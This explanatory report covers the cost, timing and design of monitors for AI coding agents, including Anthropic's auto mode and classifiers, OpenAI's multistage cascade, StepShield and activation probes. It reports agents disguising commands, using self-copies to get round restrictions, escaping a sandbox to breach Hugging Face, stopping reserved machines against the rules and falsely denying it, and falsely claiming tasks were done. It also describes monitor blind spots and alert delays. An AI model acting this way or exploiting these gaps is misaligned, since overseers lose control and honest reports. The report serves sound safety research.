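In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without saying that the agent could overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

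A synchronous monitor also needs a rule for what happens when it doesn't return a usable result. Auto mode blocks the action if its check on the server times out or returns an unreadable result. This protects the user, but a fault in the monitor can then stop the agent's work. If an asynchronous monitor breaks down, however, the agent continues as usual, and people may not notice that the alarms have stopped.

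On speed, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says only that tool calls may be slightly slower. As an illustration, suppose the first stage takes half a second and the second takes five seconds. If 8.5% of harmless calls go on to the second stage, the average checked call waits about 0.9 seconds. That would add 15% to a six-second step, and less to the whole run, since reads and edits inside the project don't wait.

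### Auto mode against human approval

Anthropic argues for making auto mode the default mainly by comparing it with the 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 143 of the planted commands and auto mode stopped 937. None of the planted commands would really have run.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Having testers check everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

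The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. The dangerous commands were a kind that auto mode handles well; its known weakness is judging whether a user has consented to something ambiguous. The study counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones auto mode or the testers would have stopped. It is good evidence that auto mode does better than people who click through routine requests, but weak evidence that it does better than a careful engineer who reads each one. Anthropic still recommends reviewing the agent's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to live systems.

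Data from real use suggest the same, though less conclusively. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users choose the mode, and they may use manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so comparing them would be misleading if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates.

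Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved monitor also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a part of the test set that Anthropic never had access to, so the gain was not limited to examples Anthropic had seen.

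Wu and colleagues found a weakness that better judgement alone may not fix, because no monitor can judge the contents of a tool it has never seen. They ran Claude Code with auto mode on their 102 tasks with a hidden destructive tool, and 62.7% ended in harm. When they used Caper for the check instead, with the same agent and monitor model, 6.9% did. On their 682 other tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. They had replaced Anthropic's monitor model with OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures measure the design rather than the product.

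### An asynchronous monitor: OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI checks its own coding agents after they have acted. In March 2026 the company said its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor is one of OpenAI's most capable models, and it reads everything the agent saw and did, including the chain of thought. It can take the time to read and reason at this length because the agent doesn't wait for the check. People review the more serious alerts within 30 minutes.

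If a review comes half an hour after an action, an agent that acts every six seconds can take 300 more actions in the meantime. Whether that matters depends on what the agent is doing. OpenAI's monitor has caught agents encoding commands to disguise them, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. The first two may do no lasting damage by themselves, and OpenAI can still learn from a later review that its models behave this way. If an upload succeeded, OpenAI could use the review only to find out which files had been exposed.

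SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for signs such as coherent scheming, where a model works against its overseers. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from OpenAI's own staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. That is fewer than one run in 10,000, or about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to review each one promptly.

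Such a low number is reassuring only if the monitor rarely misses anything. OpenAI's evidence for this is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. But employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its actions from them might also hide them from the monitor. This is therefore better evidence that the monitor catches clumsy misbehaviour, which seems to be most of what OpenAI has seen, than that it catches deliberate evasion. The company has said it has not yet detected any real sabotage or scheming.

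SecurityBrief New Zealand also reported that a faster version could eventually check actions before they run. OpenAI has since taken a smaller step. In July 2026 it added a monitor for long-running models that it says can pause a session until the user has looked at it. The action that raised the alarm may already have run, but the pause stops the 300 that might have followed. Pausing automatically removes most of the response time from the condition, leaving mainly the detection time.

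### Alarms at the wrong moment

Tests of monitors usually count how many harmful runs a monitor flags, so a monitor that flags a run at the last step scores the same as one that flags it in time to stop the damage. Felicia and colleagues built StepShield, a collection of 9,429 coding-agent transcripts, to measure this difference in timing. In each harmful transcript, a label marks the first step at which the agent does something wrong.

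Three measures describe the timing of alarms. The early intervention rate is the share of flagged harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or within the next three. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the alarm, and it is negative if the alarm comes before that step. Tokens saved is the fraction of the harmful part of a run that the alarm would have prevented, excluding alarms that came too early.

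One of the monitors tested is a list of 847 text patterns that security specialists associate with attacks. It needs no AI model and takes almost no time to run. Another is the GPT-4.1 mini monitor described above, which reads the run step by step. The table compares the two on 216 runs that were not used to develop either one, and also gives the GPT-4.1 mini monitor's results on a larger set of 1,278 runs.

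| | Text patterns, 216 runs | GPT-4.1 mini, 216 runs | GPT-4.1 mini, 1,278 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 86% | 95% | 62% |
| Of those, flagged in time | 23% | 89% | 59% |
| All harmful runs flagged in time | 20% | 85% | 37% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 78% | 6% | 36% |

The text patterns did nearly as well as the model on the measure in the first row, but they also flagged most harmless runs, and an alarm at a random step would have come in time just as often, in 24% of runs. On average, the patterns raised the alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong. If each alarm stopped the agent, the patterns would prevent the harm in these runs, but only by stopping nearly every run. If a person reviewed each alarm instead, they would find nothing wrong, let the agent continue, and perhaps take the next alarm less seriously.

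The model's results are harder to interpret. Felicia and colleagues treat the smaller set as the reliable one because the harmless runs in the larger set came from the same templates as the material used to develop the monitors, which they think made these runs unusually hard for the model. That could explain the extra false alarms, but not why the model caught only 62% of the harmful runs in the larger set, compared with 95% in the smaller one. The 85% figure is not reliable, but the model's alarms were better timed than the other monitor's in both sets, so that finding is fairly secure.

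The allowance of three steps also has to fit the action. For an agent that acts every six seconds, three steps take 18 seconds, which is early enough for a code change but too late for an upload. On the larger set, the model's early intervention rate was 34% with an allowance of one step, 59% with three and 91% with ten. A developer who knows how soon an action would cause harm can set the allowance to match, and may then judge the same monitor very differently. Tokens saved is a less useful measure because it counts all tokens equally, and a command that deletes a database may be only a few tokens long.

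Older models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote StepShield's runs to order, and each run has only three to 20 steps. The model's early intervention rate fell from 71% for the shortest runs to 47% for the longest. The real coding runs that Park and colleagues studied averaged more than 80 steps. If the rate keeps falling as runs get longer, alarms in ordinary use will come in time less often than any figure in the table suggests.

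## Cheap checks on everything, costly checks on what they flag

A cascade is a chain of monitors in which the first uses little compute to screen everything and passes suspicious cases to monitors that use more. Anthropic's auto mode is a small cascade in which a slower reasoning check reviews only the actions that a quick check has blocked. Anthropic estimates that another of its cascades uses about 1% as much compute as the system it protects, while OpenAI estimates about 20% for one of its own.

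### The cost of two stages

Every case goes through the first stage, but only some go on to the second. The expected cost of checking a case is therefore

cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

where the escalation rate is the share of cases that the first stage passes on. The saving disappears if the first stage is too expensive or escalates too much. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, for example, the cascade saves money only when it escalates fewer than two thirds of cases.

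Harmful actions are rare, so nearly all the cases that reach the second stage are false alarms. The escalation rate is therefore close to the first stage's false-positive rate, and the second stage uses most of its compute to clear harmless cases.

Suppose a fleet takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. The first stage costs 0.05 cents per action and the second costs 1 cent. The first stage escalates 5% of actions, including 95 of the harmful ones, and the second stage recognises 90% of the harmful actions it receives. Each stage then costs about $500 a day, or $1,000 in total. Running the second stage on every action would cost $10,000 a day.

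### What the first stage misses

The second stage never sees the five harmful actions that the first stage let through. It catches about 86 of the other 95, so the cascade catches about 86% of all harmful actions. In general,

share caught = share the first stage escalates × share of those that the second stage recognises

Even a perfect second stage would catch only 95 of the 100, so a developer who wants to catch more has to make the first stage escalate more. The table shows the extra resources that might take in the example.

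| Actions escalated | Harmful actions escalated | Harmful actions caught | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 63 | $600 |
| 5% | 95 | 86 | $1,000 |
| 20% | 99 | 89 | $2,500 |
| Everything, with no first stage | 100 | 90 | $10,000 |

Escalating 20% instead of 5% costs about $400 for each additional harmful action caught. Removing the first stage costs another $7,500 a day and catches about one more harmful action. Whether that is worth the money depends on the harm the action would do, which could range from deleting a draft to leaking a customer database.

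The table assumes that the second stage is equally likely to recognise every harmful action. The cascade loses fewer detections than the table suggests if both stages tend to miss the same well-disguised actions, and more if they tend to miss different ones. A simple cascade raises an alarm only when both stages flag an action, so it never raises more false alarms than the second stage would alone.

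### When the escalation rate rises

A developer has to buy or reserve hardware for an expected escalation rate, but the real rate can change suddenly. A new version of the agent might work in an unfamiliar way that the first stage flags, or many agents might start misbehaving at once. If the rate in the example rose from 5% to 50%, the daily cost would rise from $1,000 to $5,500.

Delay would probably be a bigger problem than money. Suppose the second stage has enough hardware for 100,000 cases a day, twice the normal load. At an escalation rate of 50%, cases arrive five times as fast as it can process them. A case that arrives seven and a half minutes into the surge waits half an hour, and one that arrives after an hour waits four hours. A synchronous cascade would hold up the agents for that long, and an asynchronous one would raise its alarms later and later. The developer could check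 the most suspicious cases first, or pause any agent whose case is in the queue.

Felicia and colleagues found a much steadier escalation rate in their tests with StepShield. When they raised the share of harmful runs from 1% to 20%, the share of steps escalated rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. But their first stage was the list of text patterns, which is poor at telling harmful steps from harmless ones, so the escalation rate barely depended on how many runs were harmful. With a better first stage, the rate rises more when harmful actions become more common. In the example above, it would rise from 5% to 23% if a fifth of all actions became harmful.

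The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much compute a thorough investigation can need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI to go through about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on this work, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on analysing the agents' message board. OpenAI had to raise METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. This was a special investigation weeks after the event, but a cascade whose last stage investigates in similar depth would also need a lot of spare capacity.

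### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what its models may discuss. The first generation, from early 2025, used one classifier to check every user input and another to check every model output. Anthropic reports that this increased compute use by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

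*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both figures. Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the model's reply together with the user's question, which was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. It then put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute, and set its threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

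These figures fit the compute formula. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating nothing would have cut the total by only 23%, so any larger saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

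The final version uses an activation probe as its first stage, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical activity instead of its text. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already done most of the computation. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055 units of compute, about an eighth of the previous 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold reduction.

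The table compares the four designs. Anthropic measured detection by paying people to look for ways to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. A serious failure is a method that got detailed answers to more than five.

| Design | Compute, with the first generation at 100 | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
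| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, which cut the second-stage classifier's compute to a third without a cascade. Adding the smaller classifier in front then reduced compute by a factor of 1.8, and replacing that classifier with a probe reduced it by another factor of eight.

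The evidence on detection is weaker than the evidence on compute. The final version has the lowest failure rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single failure, so the true rate could easily be as high as those of the designs above it. The results still suggest that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute the system needs without making it much easier to defeat.

Anthropic ran the final version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. It refused 0.05% of exchanges, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by the researchers' newer version of the first-generation design. The two-stage cascade that uses more compute refused slightly less than the final version.

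The estimate of about 1% added compute applies to a different model, Claude Opus 4. It is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. Sonnet 4.5 is smaller and costs less to run, so the same classifier would presumably add more than 1% to its compute. In general, the same cascade should add a larger percentage when the monitored agent is cheap to run than when it is expensive.

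Unlike a simple cascade, the final version also combines the scores of the probe and the second-stage classifier when the probe escalates an exchange, giving the probe slightly more weight. This lets the cascade do better than its second stage alone. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get forbidden answers, a cascade of this kind stopped more than the second-stage classifier did when it read everything, and used about a hundredth of the compute. Exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate still get no second check.

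### StepShield: screening with rules

A first stage can be cheaper still if it uses no AI model. Felicia and colleagues ran their 847 text patterns before the GPT-4.1 mini monitor. The patterns give each step a confidence score between 0 and 1. The patterns alone classify steps that score at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, and the model reads only the rest, which made up 25.8% of steps. At $0.0003 for each step the model reads, monitoring cost about $0.08 per thousand steps instead of $0.30, a saving of 74.2%.

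The calculation assumes that the patterns cost nothing to run, which is nearly true, although someone has to maintain them. It also assumes a fixed price per step the model reads, however much of the history it sees. Most importantly, it ignores the effect of mistakes. The table includes them, using the smaller set of 216 runs.

| | Model alone | Patterns, then model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per thousand steps | $0.30 | $0.08 |
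| Harmful runs flagged | 95% | 76% |
| Harmful runs flagged in time | 85% | 30% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 6% | 44% |

Suppose a company has a thousand runs of about 13 steps each, and 8.1% of the runs are harmful, as in StepShield's largest test set. The cascade would save the company less than $3, but it would raise about 360 more false alarms and miss about 16 more harmful runs. The company would save less than a cent per extra false alarm, so the saving would vanish if a person took even a few seconds to dismiss each one. Felicia and colleagues estimate that a company with 10,000 agents would save about $60,000 a year, which may be less than the salary of one engineer to handle the alarms.

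The false alarms may be less of a problem than this suggests. On StepShield's larger set of 1,278 runs, the cascade flagged 26% of harmless runs and the model alone flagged 36%, whereas on the smaller set the cascade flagged more. But the cascade's timing was worse on both sets. On the larger one, 41% of its correct alarms came in time, compared with 59% for the model alone.

A simple cascade could not have raised more false alarms than its second stage would alone, but this one could because its patterns can raise an alarm without running the model. In Anthropic's system, the probe can let an exchange through or escalate it, but cannot refuse it without the second stage. Rules might work better as a first stage if they could only escalate, provided they escalated nearly all the harmful steps. The patterns here flagged only 86% of harmful runs, often at the wrong step, so using them this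 way would have kept the maximum detection rate low.

### OpenAI's multistage system

OpenAI built a larger cascade after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a first stage of activation classifiers that run on every token the model writes. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage. The investigators check the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

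OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after detection without anyone missing a deadline, and neither deadline applies if the first stage misses the problem.

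The August rules covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model can use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, they covered any use with tools. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It estimated that the new system used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varied substantially between kinds of training and evaluation.

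OpenAI promised more detail and published it on 29 October as *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). By then the system had four layers. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, in *OpenAI* (2026), reports that the system covered every training run, evaluation and tool environment for models at least as capable as Astra, most workloads of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex.

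| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Screen the model's internal activity, and accept many false alarms so as to miss little |
| 1. Reviewer model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls |
| 2. Investigative agent | Can read the agent's whole history and run code to test what happened |
| 3. Automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records |

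With more than two stages, the share of harmful cases caught is the product of the shares each stage passes on. If four stages each recognised 95% of the harmful cases they received, the cascade would catch only 81%. OpenAI has not published rates for its stages. Extra stages do reduce false alarms, which matters more here than in a chatbot because an alarm may interrupt three teams and stop a training run.

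OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI reports that the company does this because it is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the illustrative fleet above, a 5% sample would add about $475 a day to the $1,000 bill and find about seven harmful actions a month that the first stage had missed. That is poor value as a way of catching harm, but seven cases would be enough for the developer to notice the weakness and start correcting it.

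Sampling protects much less when nothing else screens the traffic. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. At that rate, a single harmful run has a one in 500 chance of being sampled. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

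OpenAI sends traffic from frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use straight to the reviewer model, bypassing the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The escalation rate from layer 0 to layer 1 for this traffic is effectively 100%. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work into a summary. OpenAI is also moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes, since a single turn can last a long time.

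These checks are asynchronous partly for speed and partly because their results do not affect the reward in training. If a model earned less reward whenever a monitor flagged it, it might learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged. Training therefore does not have to wait for the investigation.

### How quickly OpenAI's system raises an alarm

OpenAI tested the newer system by replaying the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. NDTV Profit reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In that incident, the time to harm was long enough for a slow, asynchronous cascade. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what the agents had done, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform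 in an unfamiliar incident.

A real case in September gives somewhat better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. High-priority alerts now typically reach people within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

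These response times don't apply everywhere. Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, the system contacts people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has switched these calls off for internal Codex traffic. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is longer than the agents took to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face.

A cascade also has to receive the traffic it is meant to check. The original incident began in evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors, so improving the later stages would not have helped. When METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. OpenAI had reported 99.9% coverage in March. It says it has fixed most of the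 faults the testers found.

### Why 1% and 20% are not comparable

Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% have different denominators. The 1% is an estimate for customers' conversations with one large model, Claude Opus 4, while the 20% covers OpenAI's monitored training, evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's classifiers also have a narrower target, help with a few kinds of weapon, which the company can describe in written rules and illustrate with as many artificial examples as it likes. OpenAI's monitors are meant to catch almost any serious way an agent might exceed its authority.

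Neither company has explained the difference in compute, so this explanation is an inference. An exchange that helps someone make a weapon is usually harmful no matter who asked for it, so a classifier can judge it from the conversation alone. Whether an agent should have copied a file or opened a network connection depends on what its user authorised, and perhaps on what the agent did an hour earlier. OpenAI's investigators have to work this out, which takes more reading and reasoning than scoring a reply.

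If the first stage uses almost no compute, the overhead is roughly the escalation rate multiplied by the ratio of the compute for a second look to the compute for the activity it covers. Anthropic's overhead is 1% and its escalation rate is 5.5%, so a second look uses about 18% as much compute as producing the exchange. OpenAI's overhead is about 20%. If it also escalated 5.5%, its investigators would have to use 3.6 times as much compute as the agents they investigate. If they used only as much as the agents, OpenAI would have to be escalating 20%.

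Another possible explanation is that a reviewer reads all the traffic that bypasses the probes, which could account for most of the 20% without any expensive investigations. In the earlier illustrative table of cost ratios, the ratio for a monitor the same size as the agent was 14% if it read each step once, and 21% if it reread the whole transcript at every tenth step. This explanation holds only if OpenAI was already sending this traffic straight to a reviewer in August, when it made the estimate.

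How much a developer should escalate also depends on the harm a missed case could do. Anthropic's classifiers back up models that are already trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a would-be weapon maker still has to carry out the instructions. An agent with network access can do damage as soon as it acts, so OpenAI has reason to accept a higher escalation rate for such agents, at least until it knows how much its probes miss.

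## Reading a model's internal activity instead of its text

Anthropic and OpenAI both use activation probes as the first stage of a cascade, because a probe can reuse computation that the agent has already done. How much computation this saves depends on how the probe gets its input. Some probes add a few thousand arithmetic operations to an agent's step, while others require a large model to process the whole transcript again.

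### From activity to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, produces 5,120 activations per token at each layer. These activations represent information about the text so far, which may include whether the agent is about to do something it shouldn't.

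To build a probe, a developer runs the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless and records the activations at one layer. A fitting procedure then gives each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. When the agent is working, the software that runs it copies the activations from the same layer and computes

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

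where the *h*s are the activations, the *w*s are the learned weights, *n* is the number of activations and *b* is a constant. The probe raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

A probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which takes one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 10,000 operations for Qwen3-32B. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 64 billion. A probe that reads every token adds only about one part in six million to the computation. The probe also generates no text, so the agent never waits for a monitor to finish reasoning.

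### What *The Agent Knew* measured

*The Agent Knew*, an October 2026 preprint from the University of Southern California, compares the cost of a probe with that of a monitor that reasons. The researchers wrote 24 types of task in which a single fact decides whether the agent may take a critical action. Each task has an authorised and an unauthorised version that differ only in that fact. In one task, the agent has to cut a company's cloud bill. The most expensive item it could switch off is a group of machines that another team has reserved for a customer demonstration, and the record says nobody may stop them. An agent running on Meta's Muse Glimmer stopped them anyway and only then asked for permission. When permission was refused, it reported that it had not stopped them.

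The probe reads the activations after the agent has finished reasoning and before it writes the tool call. It combines ten weighted sums, two at each of five layers. The table compares the compute used by the probe, the agent's turn, and a monitor that reads the agent's history and reasoning, then reasons about whether the action is a violation. The monitor's figures assume that most of its input is cached.

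| Agent | Agent's turn, trillions of operations | Reasoning monitor, trillions of operations | Monitor's compute divided by agent's | Probe's compute as a share of agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 32 | 130 | 4 | 3 billionths |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (dense) | 14 | 110 | 8 | 9 billionths |
| Gemma 4 26B (sparse) | 2.8 | 110 | 41 | 20 billionths |
| gpt-oss-20b (sparse) | 1.7 | 110 | 64 | 34 billionths |

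A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one uses only a small part of them. Gemma 4 has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion per token, so its turns need far less compute. The monitor is a separate model that processes about 4,000 tokens per action whichever agent it monitors, so its own compute barely changes. The ratio of monitor compute to agent compute is therefore much higher for a sparse agent. Sparsity doesn't explain all the differences between agents. Qwen3.8's turns use more than twice as much compute as those of the slightly larger Muse Glimmer, presumably because they are longer.

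The probe's weighted sums took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor. The complete check took 32 to 97 milliseconds, so nearly all of that time was spent on the steps around the sums. The reasoning monitor took about 33 seconds per call. If an agent that acts every six seconds had to wait for each check, the probe would make a run at most 2% longer, while the monitor would make it six and a half times as long.

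This comparison overstates how much compute text monitors need. A monitor can answer without reasoning, as the first stage of Anthropic's auto mode does, and a small one can answer this way in about half a second. The probe would still be much faster and use much less compute, but the difference would be smaller than a factor of a billion.

### What the probe caught

The table shows how well the probe did at three points in a run, measured by AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The word-based classifier is a simple program that scores a transcript by its words. The researchers trained it on the same kind of labelled examples as the probe.

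| What the monitor predicts, and when | Probe | Word-based classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation, just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A violation, just before the agent writes the tool call | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| A false report, when the agent has instructions to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Before the agent has thought about what to do, no monitor can predict much. Once it has written its plan, the text monitors do about as well as the probe, because the plan is in the text. The probe most clearly outperforms the reasoning monitor when the agent has a reason to leave something out of its reasoning. When agents had no instructions to leave anything out, the word-based classifier predicted false reports better than the probe did (0.76 against 0.67).

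Like the probe, the word-based classifier needs almost no compute, and it does nearly as well just before the action. It was worse than the probe at telling violations from an agent's other actions (0.92 against 0.99) but better at telling them from the same action with authorisation (0.95 against 0.92). A developer who already has labelled examples and can read the agent's reasoning should try a word-based classifier before building a probe.

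The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag about 10% of authorised critical actions. In the main test it flagged 7% to 14% of these, depending on the agent, and 84% to 98% of violations. If a cascade passed 10% of all actions to the reasoning monitor, the monitor would use 40% as much compute as a Qwen3.8 agent and 640% as much as a gpt-oss agent. Most actions are not critical, so the real escalation rate should be lower, but even at 1% the added compute would be 4% to 64% of the agent's.

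The strongest argument for a check that uses so little compute is that one check per run is not enough. When the researchers used the probe to redirect a Gemma agent once, at the moment of decision, 70% of the violations this initially prevented occurred within the next six turns. They then checked every action, redirected the agent at the first alarm and sent later alarms to a simulated approver that had the rules. The share of unauthorised runs with a violation fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma and from 41% to 7% for Qwen3.8, but only from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss. The agents completed about as much authorised work as before. All the tools were simulated, so the results do not measure how often these agents would break rules in real work.

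### Probes that cost more

In 2025, Anthropic was testing several ways to reuse a model's computation. At the time, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with biological weapons at lower cost. Their simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly changed the average. This probe did worse than a separate classifier that cost 0.6% as much as the main model.

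A better version scored each token and kept a running average that gave half its weight to the newest token:

new average = 0.5 × latest score + 0.5 × previous average

The prompt's score was the highest value the average reached. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% to 9% as much compute as the main model. Another probe did similarly well by reading the activations at a question added to the end of the prompt, which asked whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the main model needs 3% extra compute to process this question. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. They estimated that it used about 4% as much compute as the main model, and it performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%.

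Anthropic kept the true costs confidential, and some of these estimates, including the 4%, are only illustrative. The tests also covered prompts, not agents' actions, and the attackers who wrote those prompts had been trying to fool different classifiers. The work now matters mainly as background to the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic tested against people trying to defeat it.

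*DART: a second reading of the transcript.* DART, the monitor in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, looks for harmful requests split across several messages by measuring how far the agent's activations have moved since the start of the run:

total score = **u** · (current activations − activations at the start)

Here **u** is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Ordinary tool use also moves the activations, which can hide an attack over a long run. The researchers removed the directions in which activations usually move during harmless runs. On a test with harmful instructions planted in otherwise normal runs, this raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model, with no false alarms. Each model's result comes from only 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs.

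DART's calculation takes about 0.02 milliseconds, but the version the researchers tested added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step because it ran the agent's model a second time over the whole conversation to obtain the activations. This second run avoids changing the software that serves the agent. The researchers expect DART to add only about 0.02 milliseconds if a developer builds it into the agent's own forward pass.

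The test conversations were only a few thousand tokens long, but in long runs the second reading would take a lot of compute. In the earlier illustrative run of 100 steps, a model that rereads everything at every step without a cache uses about seven times as much compute as the agent. Keeping a separate cache would reduce this to about 86% of the agent's compute, and reading the activations during the agent's own pass would reduce it to almost nothing. The same probe could therefore use the least compute of any monitor in this comparison or be among those that use the most, depending on how it gets the activations.

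Some agents claim to have finished a task when they haven't. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song et al., 2026) presents a probe to detect this. The probe combines activations from the first step of a run, a weighted average of those from the last two or three steps, and those from the current step. For Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about six million operations, including compressing the input. That is about 0.04% of the operations the model uses to process one token.

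Responding to an alarm takes much more compute. MCAIR makes the agent review its own work up to twice for each of three alarms during the run, and up to twice more before the final report. This can add eight model calls to a run, each of which rereads the context and writes new text. With MCAIR, the share of runs with a false claim of success fell from an average of 57% to 16% across two models and three sets of instructions. The researchers had made most of the tasks impossible, so both false claims and justified alarms would be rarer in normal use.

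The probe's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for two older models that read the transcripts, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap is real, but the probe's score is less impressive than it looks because every false claim in the data came from an impossible task, while 63% of the honest runs came from possible tasks. A monitor that only distinguished impossible tasks from possible ones would reach an AUC of about 0.82.

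| Monitor | Extra work | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| *The Agent Knew* | Ten weighted sums per action | About a hundred-millionth of the agent's compute |
| Anthropic's running average | One weighted sum per token | About 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Anthropic's added question | The model reads a question after each prompt | About 3% |
| Anthropic's retrained layer | One extra layer | About 4% (illustrative) |
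| DART, built into the agent's pass | One weighted sum per step | 0.02 milliseconds per step (estimated) |
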